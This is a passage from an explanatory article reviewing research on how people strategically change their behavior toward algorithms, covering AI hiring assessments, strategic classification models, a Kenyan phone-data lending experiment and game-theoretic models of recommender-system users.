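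People chose whether to read the notices, so part of this difference may come from the kind of person who reads them. Either way, a company that relies on notices like these would collect data from two groups that behave differently, and might not know which users belong to which group.

### People who think an AI is assessing them

Job applicants have more to gain than music listeners from working out what an algorithm rewards. In *AI assessment changes human behavior*, Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) tested whether people describe themselves differently when they think an AI will assess them, using 12 studies with 13,342 participants in total. They expected applicants to emphasize their analytical side and play down their intuition, because people tend to believe that AI values analysis.

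In one study, applicants who expected an algorithm to assess them presented themselves as slightly more analytical than those who expected a person. The 1,789 applicants wanted to join a pool of research participants, and the researchers truthfully told them that their answers would determine who got in. They ranked eight attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, by how well each described them. The ranks of the analytical attributes add up to 10 if they take the top four places and 26 if they take the bottom four. The median total was 18, an even balance, among applicants who expected a person, and 16 among those who expected an algorithm. This difference is equivalent to moving one analytical attribute up two places. Later studies found the shift again.

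Another study compared these self-descriptions with how people describe themselves when nobody is assessing them. On a 7-point scale of how analytically they approach tasks, participants averaged 5.42 with no assessment, 5.60 with a human assessor and 5.85 with an AI. Many of them answered again at least four days later with a different assessor. Goergen and colleagues calculate that 27 percent of people would get a job requiring a score above 6 when an AI assessed them but not when a person did. Some of them would have crossed that threshold even with the same assessor, since people's answers to such questions vary from day to day.

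To test whether the belief about AI was causing the shift, the researchers tried to change that belief. In one study, they asked some applicants to write down why their expectations about the algorithm might be wrong. These applicants then described themselves about as analytically as people with a human assessor did. In another, they told applicants that algorithms can process emotions and intuition, and asked them to write down why an algorithm might focus on these. This reversed the effect, and applicants ranked the analytical attributes lower than people with a human assessor did.

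This experiment gives the clearest evidence of any here that beliefs about an algorithm drive strategic behavior. Applicants adjusted their self-descriptions in whichever direction they thought the algorithm would reward. Demand effects are also less of a concern than in the music experiment, because real applicants try to match the assessor's criteria too.

Many employers use AI to screen applicants but leave the final decision to a person. When Goergen and colleagues described this arrangement to participants, the participants still presented themselves as more analytical than they did to a human alone, but less analytical than they did to an AI alone.

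The evidence from real job markets is weaker. Goergen and colleagues advertised two identical event-planning jobs on Upwork, a site for freelancers, and said that an AI would assess applications for one and a human for the other. The 278 applicants rated themselves from 1 (strongly intuitive) to 7 (strongly analytical). Applicants for the AI-assessed job averaged 4.41, and applicants for the human-assessed job averaged 4.02. The researchers couldn't guarantee random assignment on the site, and the difference was only just statistically significant.

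They also surveyed 1,421 people who had taken a hiring assessment from Equalture, which makes games for screening applicants. The more these people suspected that an algorithm was assessing them, the more they said they had adjusted their behavior. But the correlation was only 0.12, so differences in suspicion account for less than 2 percent of the variation in how much people said they had adjusted. Equalture hadn't told them who or what was assessing them, so some may have had only a vague idea of what to adjust to.

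### How common is strategic behavior?

Some recommender-system researchers think strategic behavior is mainly a problem with content providers. In *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems*, Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz (2023) expect both users and providers to act in their own interests, but expect providers to be more strategic. If most users are naive most of the time, a designer could keep the exogeneity assumption for users and concentrate on providers.

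There is a good case for this view. A creator's income may depend on how widely a platform distributes her videos, while a viewer who gets a bad recommendation loses a few seconds. Creators can also see how many people each video reached, so they can tell whether a tactic worked. People do adapt when they have more to gain, as Goergen's applicants did. People in Kenya also adapted when an algorithm based their payments on how they used their smartphones. But people usually have less to gain from what they do on a music or video app. In the music experiment, the promise of recommendations had little detectable effect on infrequent users of such apps.

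The main evidence on the other side is the survey by Cen and colleagues, in which 47 percent of answers were classified as strategic, but this evidence is weak. Cen and colleagues asked participants, who had just finished an experiment on the subject, whether they "ever" try to talk to their algorithm or hide things from it, and gave examples of how they might do so. ChatGPT classified the answers ten times, and the share it labeled strategic had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points across runs. It labeled 28 percent not strategic and 25 percent unclear.

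But even if the figure is right, users could still be mostly naive, as claimed, because the survey counts people who sometimes act strategically and the claim is about how they usually act. Suppose a listener plays 200 songs in a month and presses like on ten. She enjoys five of them. The other five are mediocre songs by artists she loves, and she presses like so that the app will keep playing those artists, as one survey respondent reported doing. She behaves naively toward 195 of the songs, but half of her likes are misleading as a measure of what she enjoys.

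Users may well be naive most of the time, but a designer who treats every like as a sign of enjoyment could still be badly wrong. Users can easily use likes strategically because pressing the button takes little effort and doesn't change the song that is playing. Manipulating watch time means giving up something enjoyable or sitting through something dull, so people probably do it less. This would fit the weaker results for dwell time in the music experiment.

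To measure this, a platform could truthfully tell a random sample of its users which signals its algorithm relies on most. It could then compare their behavior with other users' over the next few hours, before their feeds have had much time to diverge. The measured effect would probably be too small, since many people wouldn't read the explanation and others would already have worked out the signals from their feeds.

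## Strategic classification: when people change their data to get a better decision

People have more reason to study an algorithm when it decides whether they get a loan, a job or a place at a school. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) proposed a mathematical model of how people respond to such decisions. Its first example is school admissions. Children whose parents own many books tend to do well at school, so a school could use the number of books in an applicant's home to predict success. But books are cheap, and parents who hear about the rule can buy books that nobody will read. The number of books then becomes a worse predictor, because the extra books don't change the children.

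### The system moves first

Hardt and colleagues describe a game with two moves. First, the system publishes a rule f, which accepts or rejects people based on their *features* x, the facts about them that the system can see. Then each person, knowing the rule, can change their features from x to x′ at a cost c(x, x′). If acceptance is worth 1 and rejection is worth 0, a person's best response is

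Δ(x) = the x′ that maximizes f(x′) − c(x, x′)

where f(x′) is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. Someone the system would accept anyway does nothing. Anyone else looks for the cheapest change that would get them accepted, and makes it if it costs less than acceptance is worth.

The system wants to accept the people who qualified before anyone changed anything. Let h(x) be 1 for a person whose original features qualify them and 0 for everyone else. The *strategic loss* of a rule is the share of people it gets wrong after they have responded:

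L(f) = P[f(Δ(x)) ≠ h(x)]

Ordinary machine learning looks for the rule that minimizes P[f(x) ≠ h(x)], the probability that the rule's label differs from the true one. This also minimizes error on the data people submit only if they don't change their features in response to the rule.

In what economists call a Stackelberg game, one player commits before the other responds. Here the system moves first, which is an advantage because it can work out how people would respond to each rule it might publish and then pick the rule with the lowest strategic loss. Lucas wanted economists to compare government policies in much the same way.

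### Raising the cutoff

Suppose a lender scores applicants from 0 to 100, and only those who start with a score of 50 or more will repay. A loan is worth 1 to an applicant, and each added point costs 0.1, perhaps in time and fees for opening credit lines they don't need. If the lender sets the cutoff at 50, anyone who starts at 40 or above can reach it for 1 or less, and this example assumes that applicants who would only break even still do so. The lender therefore also accepts everyone who started between 40 and 50, none of whom will repay.

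With a cutoff of 60, only applicants who start at 50 or above find it worthwhile to reach it, so the lender accepts exactly the right people. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) has a similar example, in which a cutoff of 52 instead of 50 gives perfect accuracy. But applicants who start between 50 and 60 now have to buy up to ten points each, even though they were already qualified. An applicant who starts at 50 spends as much on points as the loan is worth to them.

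The table compares four cutoffs, assuming applicants' original scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. The last column is the average amount a qualified applicant would have to spend to get accepted.

| Cutoff | Original scores of those accepted | Wrong decisions | Average cost to the qualified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 and above | 10% | 0 |
| 55 | 45 and above | 5% | 0.025 |
| 60 | 50 and above | 0% | 0.1 |
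| 70 | 60 and above | 10% | 0.4 |

In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) call the quantity in the last column the *social burden*. They proved that an institution can't improve on its results with the ordinary cutoff without increasing this burden.

Their proof assumes that people can lower their apparent chance of repaying without effort, and that raising it takes more effort the further they go. Nobody then raises it more than they need to, so any rule is equivalent to a cutoff at the lowest apparent chance of repayment it accepts. A lender that ignores gaming sets the cutoff at 50 percent. Once people start gaming, lowering the cutoff would only let in more bad borrowers, so the lender can improve its decisions only by raising it. With a higher cutoff, some qualified people need more effort to be accepted, and none need less.

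Milli and colleagues say that earlier research focused on the two extremes of ignoring gaming and minimizing errors regardless of the burden. They argue that institutions should usually choose something in between. In the table, a cutoff of 55 eliminates half the mistakes and imposes a quarter of the burden that a cutoff of 60 does. But a lender that cares only about bad loans will still choose 60, because the applicants bear the burden.

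*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* instead measures only what qualified people actually spend. By this measure, a cutoff of 70 is no worse for them than a cutoff of 60, because in both cases only people within ten points of the cutoff spend anything. But at 70, applicants between 50 and 60 spend nothing because they have given up on a loan they deserve. The social burden includes what they would have had to spend, so it rises from 0.1 to 0.4.

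Neither measure includes what unqualified people spend on gaming. At a cutoff of 50, applicants between 40 and 50 spend as much in total as applicants between 50 and 60 do at a cutoff of 60. So in this example, raising the cutoff from 50 to 60 shifts the spending from people who shouldn't get the loan to people who should, without changing the total.

### Rules with many features

A lender using a single score only has to choose a cutoff, but real systems use many features. Hardt and colleagues proved that, without assumptions about how hard it is for people to change their data, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) treats strategic classification as one case of performative prediction, in which a prediction changes what it predicts.

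Hardt and colleagues did find an efficient method for what they call separable costs, which have the form

c(x, y) = max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)}

In the simplest case, c₁ and c₂ are the same function, which gives the price of each set of features. Going from 50 books to 100 then costs as much as 50 books, and going from 100 to 50 is free. Everyone can be ranked by the price of their features, and the best rule is again a cutoff.

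*PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) criticizes the assumption of separable costs as unrealistic, because it implies that for any two people, at least one could take on the other's features at no cost. If one applicant has a high income and a short credit history, and another has a low income and a long history, each would presumably incur some cost to look like the other, but separable costs don't allow for this.

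The method of Hardt and colleagues also works when the cost of a change is the lowest of several separable costs, and any cost function on a finite set of features can take this form. But the running time grows exponentially with the number of separable costs, so the method is practical only when a few are enough.

Hardt and colleagues tested their approach on data about spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. They had to model how spammers would respond, using rough guesses about how much revenue a spammer would lose by, for example, removing a link. Their approach beat a standard classifier even when the modeled spammers gamed the system only a little and when the assumed costs were partly wrong. Because the responses were modeled, the test provides little evidence about what real people would do.

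### When some people find it easier to change

In the lending example, a cutoff of 60 works perfectly only because gaining a point takes every applicant the same effort. Suppose instead that each point takes 0.05 units of effort for half the applicants, who can therefore gain up to 20 points, and 0.2 units for the other half, who can gain only 5. With a cutoff of 60, the lender accepts people in the first group who started at 40 or above, but only those in the second group who started at 55 or above. It therefore lends to some unqualified people in the first group and turns away some qualified people in the second.

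Changing the cutoff can't fix this, because each point added between 55 and 70 keeps out equal numbers of unqualified people from the first group and qualified people from the second.

Milli and colleagues show that the social burden can fall more heavily on disadvantaged groups, and that the gap widens as the institution becomes more accurate. In this example, a cutoff of 55 imposes a burden of about 0.01 on the people who game easily and 0.05 on the others. At 60, the burdens are 0.05 and 0.2.

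*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, by Daniel Björkegren, Joshua Blumenstock and Samsun Knight, includes a simulation of how badly a rule can fail when some people can change their behavior more easily than others. A policymaker wants to pay each simulated person an amount that depends on three behaviors, but almost entirely on the first. Each extra unit of the first behavior should raise the payment by 3. That behavior is also the easiest to change, and about two in five people find all three behaviors ten times easier to change than the rest do.

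An ordinary regression on people's normal behavior finds nearly the right formula, with an average squared error of 0.27. When people respond to the formula, the error rises to 3,961. People who can easily change their behavior raise the first behavior by about 30 units, which adds about 90 to a payment that should usually be between −6 and 6, for a squared error of about 8,100. If everyone had changed by the same amount, the policymaker could have subtracted the resulting increase from every payment.

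The policymaker can refit the regression after people respond. If each new regression uses the data from all earlier rounds, the error falls to 626, then 8.4, then 4.4, and is 1.96 after 1,000 rounds. If each regression uses only the latest round, the formula never settles. When the first behavior has a high weight, people change that behavior so much that it no longer predicts the right payment. The next regression gives it almost no weight, so people stop changing it. It then predicts well again, and the following regression gives it a high weight again.

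Björkegren and his coauthors compare this with a robust rule, which accounts for people's responses from the start. Its error is 1.94 in the first round. The policymaker needs to know how hard each behavior is to change, but rough estimates are still useful. The error is 10.8 when the policymaker thinks changes are twice as hard as they are and ignores how changing one behavior makes another easier or harder to change.

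*Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025), a later version of the paper, revises the simulation so that a random half of people can change their data more easily. On the original data, from before anyone responded, the regression has an error of 0.25 and the robust rule has an error of 7.3, so a developer who tested both on that data would choose the regression by a wide margin. After people respond, the regression's error rises to 4,198, while the robust rule's is 6.9. The developer would have made the mistake Lucas warned about, which is to take good predictions under the old policy as evidence about a new one.

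The researchers picked these extreme cases to show that regression can fail. The simulated people also know the formula exactly and respond perfectly.

The system can also benefit when some people can change their data more easily than others. If reliable borrowers find it easier to gain points than unreliable borrowers do, a high score is a sign of reliability even if the points themselves mean nothing. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* includes another simulation in which gaming makes even an ordinary regression more accurate for this reason.

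### An experiment with phone data in Kenya

Björkegren and his coauthors also tested their method on real people, which they believe nobody had done before. They ran the test in Nairobi, where many people borrow from apps that analyze applicants' phone use to decide whom to lend to. About 27 percent of Kenyan adults had an outstanding digital loan at the time. Some people were already gaming these lenders. Bloomberg reported that one man used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's algorithm over several months, then took $30,000 in a day and disappeared.

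Regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they gave out cash instead. They recruited 1,557 adults, who installed an app that recorded more than 1,000 features of their phone use, such as how many texts they sent and how often they charged the battery. Each week, the app offered a challenge with a cash reward. Participants had to opt in before seeing the challenge, so they couldn't join only for the challenges they liked.

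The researchers first measured how hard each behavior was to change. In some weeks, the app paid participants the same amount whatever they did, which showed how they normally used their phones. In others, it paid a randomly chosen amount for a single behavior. One challenge offered 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call.

Björkegren and colleagues assume that a behavior gets harder to change the further a person goes, so that a change of d units costs ½cd². Someone who is paid β for each extra unit will then change the behavior by β/c units, so the researchers could estimate c for each behavior from how much people changed it in response to the payments.

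Texts were much easier to change than calls. Paying people one cent per outgoing text would lead to an estimated 29 more texts a week, while paying them one cent per outgoing call would lead to only two more calls. Incoming calls and texts were harder to change than outgoing ones. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability could change their behavior twice as easily as someone at the 10th. Many of the measurements were imprecise, but together they were strong evidence that people had responded to the payments.

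### Naive and robust rules

In the last part of the experiment, the app rewarded people for using their phones like a certain kind of person. One challenge offered up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed that the participant had a high income. The researchers randomly assigned each participant a naive rule or a robust one. The naive rule was a standard regression fitted to normal phone use. For a single behavior, the robust rule instead picks the α and β that minimize the average of

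[y − α − β(x + β/c)]²

where y is the payment the person should get, x is their normal behavior and β/c is how much they will change it. The naive rule leaves out β/c. In practice, both rules used up to three behaviors, and the robust rule allowed for differences in c between people.

High earners tended to make more calls and send fewer texts. The naive rule for income therefore added 0.63 cents for each outgoing call and subtracted 0.40 cents for each outgoing text. The robust rule still added 0.54 cents for each call but subtracted only 0.11 cents for each text. It also used evening texts, which were harder to change, instead of the incoming texts that the naive rule used.

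The researchers also varied what people knew. Some participants saw only the characteristic the app rewarded, while others also saw the formula and a calculator for their earnings. Across all the challenges, 61 percent of the estimated changes in behavior among people who didn't see the formula were in the direction that lowered their payment. Among people who saw it, 75 percent were in the direction that raised their payment. Most of these estimates weren't statistically significant, but the contrast suggests that people were wrong about how their phones reveal who they are. The naive rule was only slightly less accurate when people had to guess the formula than it had been on normal behavior.

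The table shows the typical error in dollars (the square root of the average squared error) across eight characteristics, including income, intelligence and marital status.

| | Naive rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Normal behavior | 3.66 | 3.74 |
| People didn't see the formula | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| People saw the formula | 4.64 | 4.13 |
| Model's forecast for people who saw the formula | 7.78 | 4.02 |

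Showing people the formula increased the naive rule's error by 23 percent. When people saw the formula under the robust rule, the error was only 9 percent higher than the naive rule's error with the formula hidden. With the formula shown under both rules, the robust rule's error was 11 percent lower, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.02). Average payments were also slightly lower under the robust rule, at $3.54 instead of $3.96.

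Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026), in the online appendix to a newer version of *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, report the same errors. They also say they chose characteristics partly because the two rules differed enough to be worth comparing, so the benefit of a robust rule might be smaller for a characteristic picked at random.

The appendix also repeats the comparison without people who had previously been paid to change the same behaviors one at a time, since they may have learned from the practice. When people saw the formula, the robust rule still did better, with an error of $4.11 compared with $4.68 for the naive rule. But the naive rule's error was higher, at $5.12, for people who hadn't seen the formula. That estimate is noisy, with a standard error of 45 cents, but it makes the 23 percent loss from disclosure less certain than the robust rule's advantage.

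The results for income alone are weak. The robust rule's error was 5 percent lower when people saw the formula, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.50). Phone use explained only about 3 percent of the variation in income, so even without gaming, neither rule could do much better than paying everyone the same amount.

The experiment may also understate how much people would game a real lender. Each challenge lasted less than a week, and someone who depends on loans has much longer to find easy ways to look creditworthy.

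### Estimating costs without an experiment

Few companies will run a months-long experiment before they publish a rule, so Björkegren and colleagues tested whether a survey could provide useful estimates of how hard each behavior is to change. They asked 171 people, mostly online workers, to predict how Kenyans would respond to payments for various phone behaviors. One respondent pointed out that if calls earned 2 cents a second and cost 4 cents a minute, people would call a friend and leave the line open all day.

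The survey estimates of how hard each behavior is to change had a correlation of only 0.30 with the estimates from the experiment, but they were still fairly useful for predicting income. In simulations where people knew the formula, the error was $3.88 for the naive rule, $3.64 for a robust rule based on the survey, and $3.59 for one based on the experiment. Neither set of estimates made much difference for predicting intelligence. Building a robust rule may mostly require knowing which behaviors are very easy to change, and people can often guess that.

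A company could also leave out the behaviors that are easiest to change. Björkegren and colleagues found that this makes rules harder to game but sometimes less accurate, because some of those behaviors, such as the average battery level of a person's phone, are among the best predictors. The robust rule can give such a behavior a small weight instead of none.

### Gaming and real improvement

Hardt and colleagues judge a rule by people's original features, so in their model changing them never makes anyone more qualified. This is reasonable for the Kenyan experiment, since sending fewer texts doesn't make anyone richer. But a student who studies for an exam ends up knowing more. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* explicitly leaves out such cases.

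The best cutoff can be different when people really improve. Suppose that applicants in the lending example can raise their scores only by getting better at managing money, so that anyone who reaches 50 will repay. With a cutoff of 50, the applicants between 40 and 50 improve, get their loans and pay them back. With a cutoff of 60, they don't try to improve, and the lender correctly rejects them. The lender makes no mistakes either way, so if it cares only about accuracy, it has no reason to prefer the lower cutoff. But with the higher one, a tenth of all applicants miss the chance to become good borrowers.

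In practice, changes are often a mixture of the two. If half of each added point is real improvement, the lowest cutoff that keeps out all bad borrowers is 55. An applicant who starts at 45 and reaches 55 has really improved to 50. More generally, if a fraction q of each point is real, the lowest safe cutoff is 60 − 10q.

The lender can't learn q from its old records, which show that people with high scores repay but not whether raising someone's score makes them more likely to repay. This is a question about cause and effect, hence the title of a 2020 paper by Miller, Milli and Hardt, *Strategic classification is causal modeling in disguise*. To find q, the lender could give a random group of applicants a reason to raise their scores, lend to all applicants regardless of score, and see whether that group repays more often than the rest.

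### People who don't respond perfectly

Milli and colleagues acknowledge that people are unlikely to find the exact best response. The Kenyan results support this. The model predicted an error of $7.78 for the naive rule when people saw the formula, but the actual error was only $4.64. Participants also responded less to losing money for a behavior than to earning money for it. In focus groups, people had trouble with decimals, so the researchers rewrote the formulas in whole numbers, such as 1 shilling for every 10 texts.

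A rule designed for applicants who all respond perfectly can do as much harm as one that ignores their responses. Suppose that only half the applicants in the lending example try to change their scores. At a cutoff of 50, the lender wrongly accepts half of those between 40 and 50. At 60, it wrongly rejects half of those between 50 and 60, who qualify but don't know that they need a higher score. Both cutoffs lead to the same number of mistakes. A cutoff of 60 is more accurate only if more than half the applicants would game the score. If fewer would, the lender rejects more honest, qualified applicants than unqualified ones who gamed their scores.

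Björkegren and colleagues describe how to extend their model to people who are unsure about the decision rule. Each person responds to the rule they think the system uses, and people who dislike risk change their behavior less when they are unsure. The extension suits platforms whose users have only folk theories about the algorithm, but the designer has to estimate what people believe about the rule as well as how hard it is for them to change their behavior.

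The robust rule worked reasonably well in Kenya even though the model overestimated how much damage gaming would do to the naive rule. Björkegren and colleagues think this is because the model's estimates were still good enough to identify and avoid rules that were easy to game. If that's right, a designer may not need an accurate model of how people respond, as long as the model ranks the rules correctly.

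### Users who want the system to be right

In the standard game, everyone wants to be accepted, whether or not they qualify. This makes sense for loans, but people often want the system to make the right decision about them. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* allows people to want different outcomes, and in 2022 Levanon and Rosenfeld studied the case where users' goals match the system's.

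For example, a language school might put students who score 50 or more on a test in its advanced class. A student who belongs in that class but scored 46 on a bad day can retake part of the test to raise their score. A student who belongs in the beginners' class has no reason to do this, even if it takes little effort, because the advanced class would be too hard. Only students the school would otherwise have misplaced change their scores, so the changes make its decisions more accurate.

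If the school treated this as gaming and raised the cutoff to 60, the student with 46 would have to gain 14 points, at a total cost of 1.4. If the right class is worth 1 to her, she wouldn't try, and she would end up in a class that is too easy, which neither she nor the school wanted. Many users of recommender systems, like the viewer who skips a cat video, are in her position, and a platform that made its recommendations harder to influence could serve them worse.

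## Strategic users of recommender systems

A horror fan who wants better film recommendations usually wants the platform to learn that he does like horror, but he may have to give misleading responses to particular films to achieve this. He gets new recommendations every day, each based partly on his earlier responses. A loan applicant who pays to raise a credit score, by contrast, deals with the lender once and wants the loan whether or not they will repay it.

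Strategic classification also assumes that people have true features, which they then spend effort or money to distort. Cen and colleagues (2023) drop this assumption. Users in their model have tastes but no true click rate on comedies, because how often they click depends on what the platform does with the clicks.

### The rules of the game

The platform moves first and commits to a finite set of user models, such as "clicks only on horror", and an algorithm p, which determines what to show based on the weight the platform currently puts on each model. The user knows both and picks a strategy q, which sets the probability of each response to each item.

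In each round, the platform shows an item, the user responds, and both receive a payoff. The platform then updates its weights on the user models by Bayes' rule. It multiplies each model's weight by the probability of the response under that model, then rescales the weights to sum to 1.

The weight tends to move to whichever user model best predicts the user's responses to the items shown, even if all the models describe the user poorly. Sometimes no model predicts best for every feed, and the weight can keep shifting among several.

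A strategic user predicts where the weights will settle under each possible strategy, and picks the strategy with the highest payoff once they have settled. If the weights could settle in more than one place under a strategy, the user assumes the one with the lowest payoff. The model can also subtract a penalty from the payoff for departing from naive behavior.

Cen and colleagues assume that only the eventual outcome matters to users. They think this matches how people reason, since users think about how a platform uses their data and not much about when. Under this assumption, a platform can't discourage strategic behavior just by waiting longer before it uses new data.

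### The horror fan

The main example is a platform that sorts films into horror and comedy. The platform earns 1 for every click. The viewer gains 1 from clicking on a film he likes, loses 1 from clicking on a film he dislikes, and gets 0 from ignoring a film. The platform has three user models, for people who click only on horror, only on comedies, or on both. It mostly shows films in proportion to the estimated probability of a click, and picks a few at random.

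Suppose the platform has 100 horror films and 100 comedies, and picks 2 percent of its recommendations at random. The viewer likes 60 of the horror films and 20 of the comedies, perhaps because those 20 are horror spoofs that the platform has classified as comedies.

If he is naive, he clicks on every film he likes. His first click on a comedy permanently rules out the horror-only model, because that model assigns it zero probability. The platform then models him as someone who will click on anything and shows him equal numbers of horror films and comedies. He likes 40 percent of what he sees.

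If the user is strategic, he never clicks on a comedy. The platform classes him as a horror fan, and 99 percent of his recommendations are horror films. He now clicks on 59 percent of what he sees. He gives up the comedies he would have enjoyed, but he is rarely shown one.

He has a reason to be strategic because the platform's categories fit his tastes only roughly. If all the films he liked were in one category, clicking honestly would get him the right feed. Being strategic also wouldn't help if he liked the same share of films in both categories.

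### Why the platform can benefit

The platform gains too, since the viewer clicks on 59 percent of its recommendations, up from 40 percent. He clicks only on films he likes, so his payoff equals the platform's, and anything he does to raise his own raises both.

Cen and colleagues prove that strategic behavior never hurts the platform in this example. They prove the same whenever the two payoffs are identical, and for some cases where they are only partly aligned. They describe strategic behavior as a form of coordination, in which the user makes up for the platform's crude user models.

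The result can fail when the platform's interests diverge from the viewer's. If a click on a comedy earned the platform ten times as much as a click on a horror film, the platform would earn 1.3 per recommendation from the naive viewer but only about 0.6 from the strategic viewer.

### Why the old data mislead

These benefits depend on the platform keeping the same algorithm. Cen and colleagues next suppose that the platform considers a filter that shows toxic films less often. In the example, the filter would flag all 100 horror films as too gory and the 80 comedies the viewer dislikes as too crude. It would cut each flagged film's chance of being shown to a tenth.

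The table shows how often he would click under each strategy.

| Viewer's strategy | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Click on every film he likes | 40% | 68% |
| Click only on horror films he likes | 59% | 58% |
| Click only on comedies he likes | 20% | 71% |

The platform's data all come from a viewer who clicks only on horror. If its user model has the right click rate for horror, the model will forecast that the filter lowers his click rate from 59 to 58 percent. But once the filter is on, his best strategy is to pass for a comedy fan, because the comedies that get through are mostly ones he likes. That would raise his click rate to 71 percent. A platform that trusted the forecast might reject a filter that would be good for everyone.

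The platform's forecast can be badly wrong even when the algorithm changes only slightly. Cen and colleagues prove that for any algorithm, there is another one as close to it as you like, and a user with some set of preferences, for which this happens. If the variance of the platform's payoff stays about the same whatever the user does, the error can be nearly as large as the gap between the best and worst payoffs the platform could predict for any user. User models detailed enough to match almost any behavior don't prevent this.

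A small change in a recommendation algorithm can change a user's best strategy. If a viewer does almost equally well by posing as a horror fan or as a comedy fan, such a change can make him switch from one to the other. The platform's records of what he clicks on are then useless, and its income could change a lot if it earns more from one kind of film.

Naive users don't cause this problem. For them, Cen and colleagues show that the forecast error is at most

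√ε · (2L + 1) · √|B|

where ε measures how coarse the set of user models is, L is how sharply the new algorithm's recommendations change when the user model changes, and |B| is the number of possible responses. With more finely spaced user models, the error shrinks toward zero.

The result for strategic users is a worst case, since the preferences and the new algorithm in the proof are chosen to make the error large. A platform therefore can't assume that its data are safe to reuse just because the new algorithm resembles the old one, but the theorem doesn't show how often real forecasts have errors this large.

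### When a better user model makes things worse

Cen and colleagues prove that adding user models can lower a platform's payoff when users are strategic, although it normally helps the platform or at least does no harm.

Suppose the three original models assume that people click on 90 percent of films in the genres they like. The horror fan clicks on only 60 percent of horror films, but if he avoids comedies, the horror-only model is still the closest match. An engineer then adds a fourth model that describes his tastes exactly, for someone who clicks on 60 percent of horror films and 20 percent of comedies.

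But the algorithm shows films in proportion to predicted clicks, so someone with these tastes gets about three horror films for every comedy. Avoiding comedies no longer changes this mix, because his record on horror films fits the new model much better than the old one. To pass for a horror-only viewer again, he would have to click on about 18 horror films he dislikes, and the benefit wouldn't make up for that. So he goes back to clicking on whatever he likes, and his click rate falls from 59 to 50 percent.

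The new model would raise the click rate from 40 to 50 percent for a naive viewer with the same tastes. So a platform that tested the model on simulated naive users would see a clear improvement.

The problem in this example is partly the algorithm, which shows the viewer many films he is unlikely to enjoy when given an accurate description of him. An engineer could avoid the loss by changing the algorithm along with the user models.

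### How much do users have to know?

The game assumes that users know the algorithm and the user models perfectly. Cen and colleagues acknowledge this is a strong assumption but expect the effects to be even worse when users know less.

I̶n̶ some cases the opposite is true.

A viewer who doesn't notice the toxicity filter will keep clicking only on horror, and the platform's forecast of 58 percent will be correct. The benefit to the platform depends on users correctly predicting what their clicks will do, so ignorance can also remove that benefit. If the horror fan wrongly believed that skipping a film made the platform show more like it, his efforts to get more horror would fill his feed with comedies.

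The game also leaves out other users, whose clicks help determine what a real platform recommends, and it treats tastes as fixed. A viewer who never clicks on comedies may lose interest in them, which the game cannot represent.

### When the platform wants something else

Many platforms make money from the time users spend on them, which may be more than users want to spend. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) studies users who can decide whether to start on something but can't control how long they stay. One example is a person who wants calm music while working but gets drawn in whenever the app plays a favorite singer.

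Shirali reverses the order of moves. Users first commit to a pattern of behavior, and the platform, which has plenty of data on it, then picks the recommendations that maximize listening time. Suppose the listener stays for 10 minutes on average when she starts on the singer and 4 minutes when she starts on calm music. To make calm music the better choice for the platform, she must refuse to start on the singer more than 60 percent of the time, since 10 × 0.4 = 4. Each time she refuses, she misses music she would have enjoyed.

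A user benefits from refusing only if she cares enough about later recommendations. Shirali proves that each type of user has a critical horizon. Users who look further ahead than this can steer the platform toward what they want, while the platform steers everyone else toward what keeps them listening. The horizon can be long, so the users who most need to be strategic may be the least likely to manage it. Adding a way to signal disinterest that takes a little effort, such as an extra click, would shorten the horizon.

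### Minorities who avoid what they like

In *Recommending to Strategic Users*, Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata (2023) find that strategic behavior can hurt users even when the platform's goals match theirs exactly. In their game, the platform first commits to a rule for turning viewing records into recommendations. It then shows each user a mix of content during a trial period, the only stage at which users can be strategic, and counts what they watch. Finally, it recommends one kind of content to each user.

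Their main example has three kinds of video, which appear equally often in the trial. Mainstream videos appeal to everyone, majority videos only to a majority group, and minority videos only to a minority group. Suppose minority users like 90 percent of mainstream videos, 90 percent of minority videos, and no majority videos. Suppose also that later recommendations count twice as much as the trial, and that users watch at most one video on average during the trial.

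The platform recommends minority videos to anyone who watched one in the trial, and to anyone who watched nothing. It recommends majority videos to everyone else. A minority user who watches whatever she likes has a 19 percent chance of watching a mainstream video but no minority video during the trial. The platform would then classify her as a majority user and show her videos she never likes.

Watching everything she likes is worth 0.60 to her during the trial and 1.45 afterwards, or 2.05 in total. If she avoids mainstream videos, she gets only 0.30 during the trial, but she is sure to get minority videos afterwards, which are worth 1.80. The total is 2.10, so she avoids mainstream videos she would have enjoyed.

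Haupt and colleagues also conclude that minority users would watch minority videos they dislike, and so appear more stereotypical than they are. Under the rule above, this would gain them nothing, because anyone who avoids mainstream videos gets minority recommendations anyway. It does help if the platform assumes that people who watched nothing belong to the majority. A minority user then has to watch at least one minority video to be recognized, so she is slightly better off watching all of them, and mainstream videos do her no harm. Which way users exaggerate therefore depends on what the platform assumes about people it knows little about.

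The incentive in this example is small and depends on the short trial. If the trial had ten times as many videos, a minority user would almost certainly watch a minority video at some point. She would lose 3 by avoiding mainstream videos and gain less than 0.1. But Haupt and colleagues prove more generally that at least some users will distort their behavior once they care enough about the future, provided that the platform recommends at least two kinds of content, no user is indifferent between them, and every user likes some but not all of each kind.

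They also prove that, with two groups, this behavior harms other members of the same group. When minority users avoid everything mainstream, the platform infers that the minority dislikes it. The platform is then more likely to misclassify a minority user who watches a mainstream video, which gives other minority users even more reason to avoid such videos.

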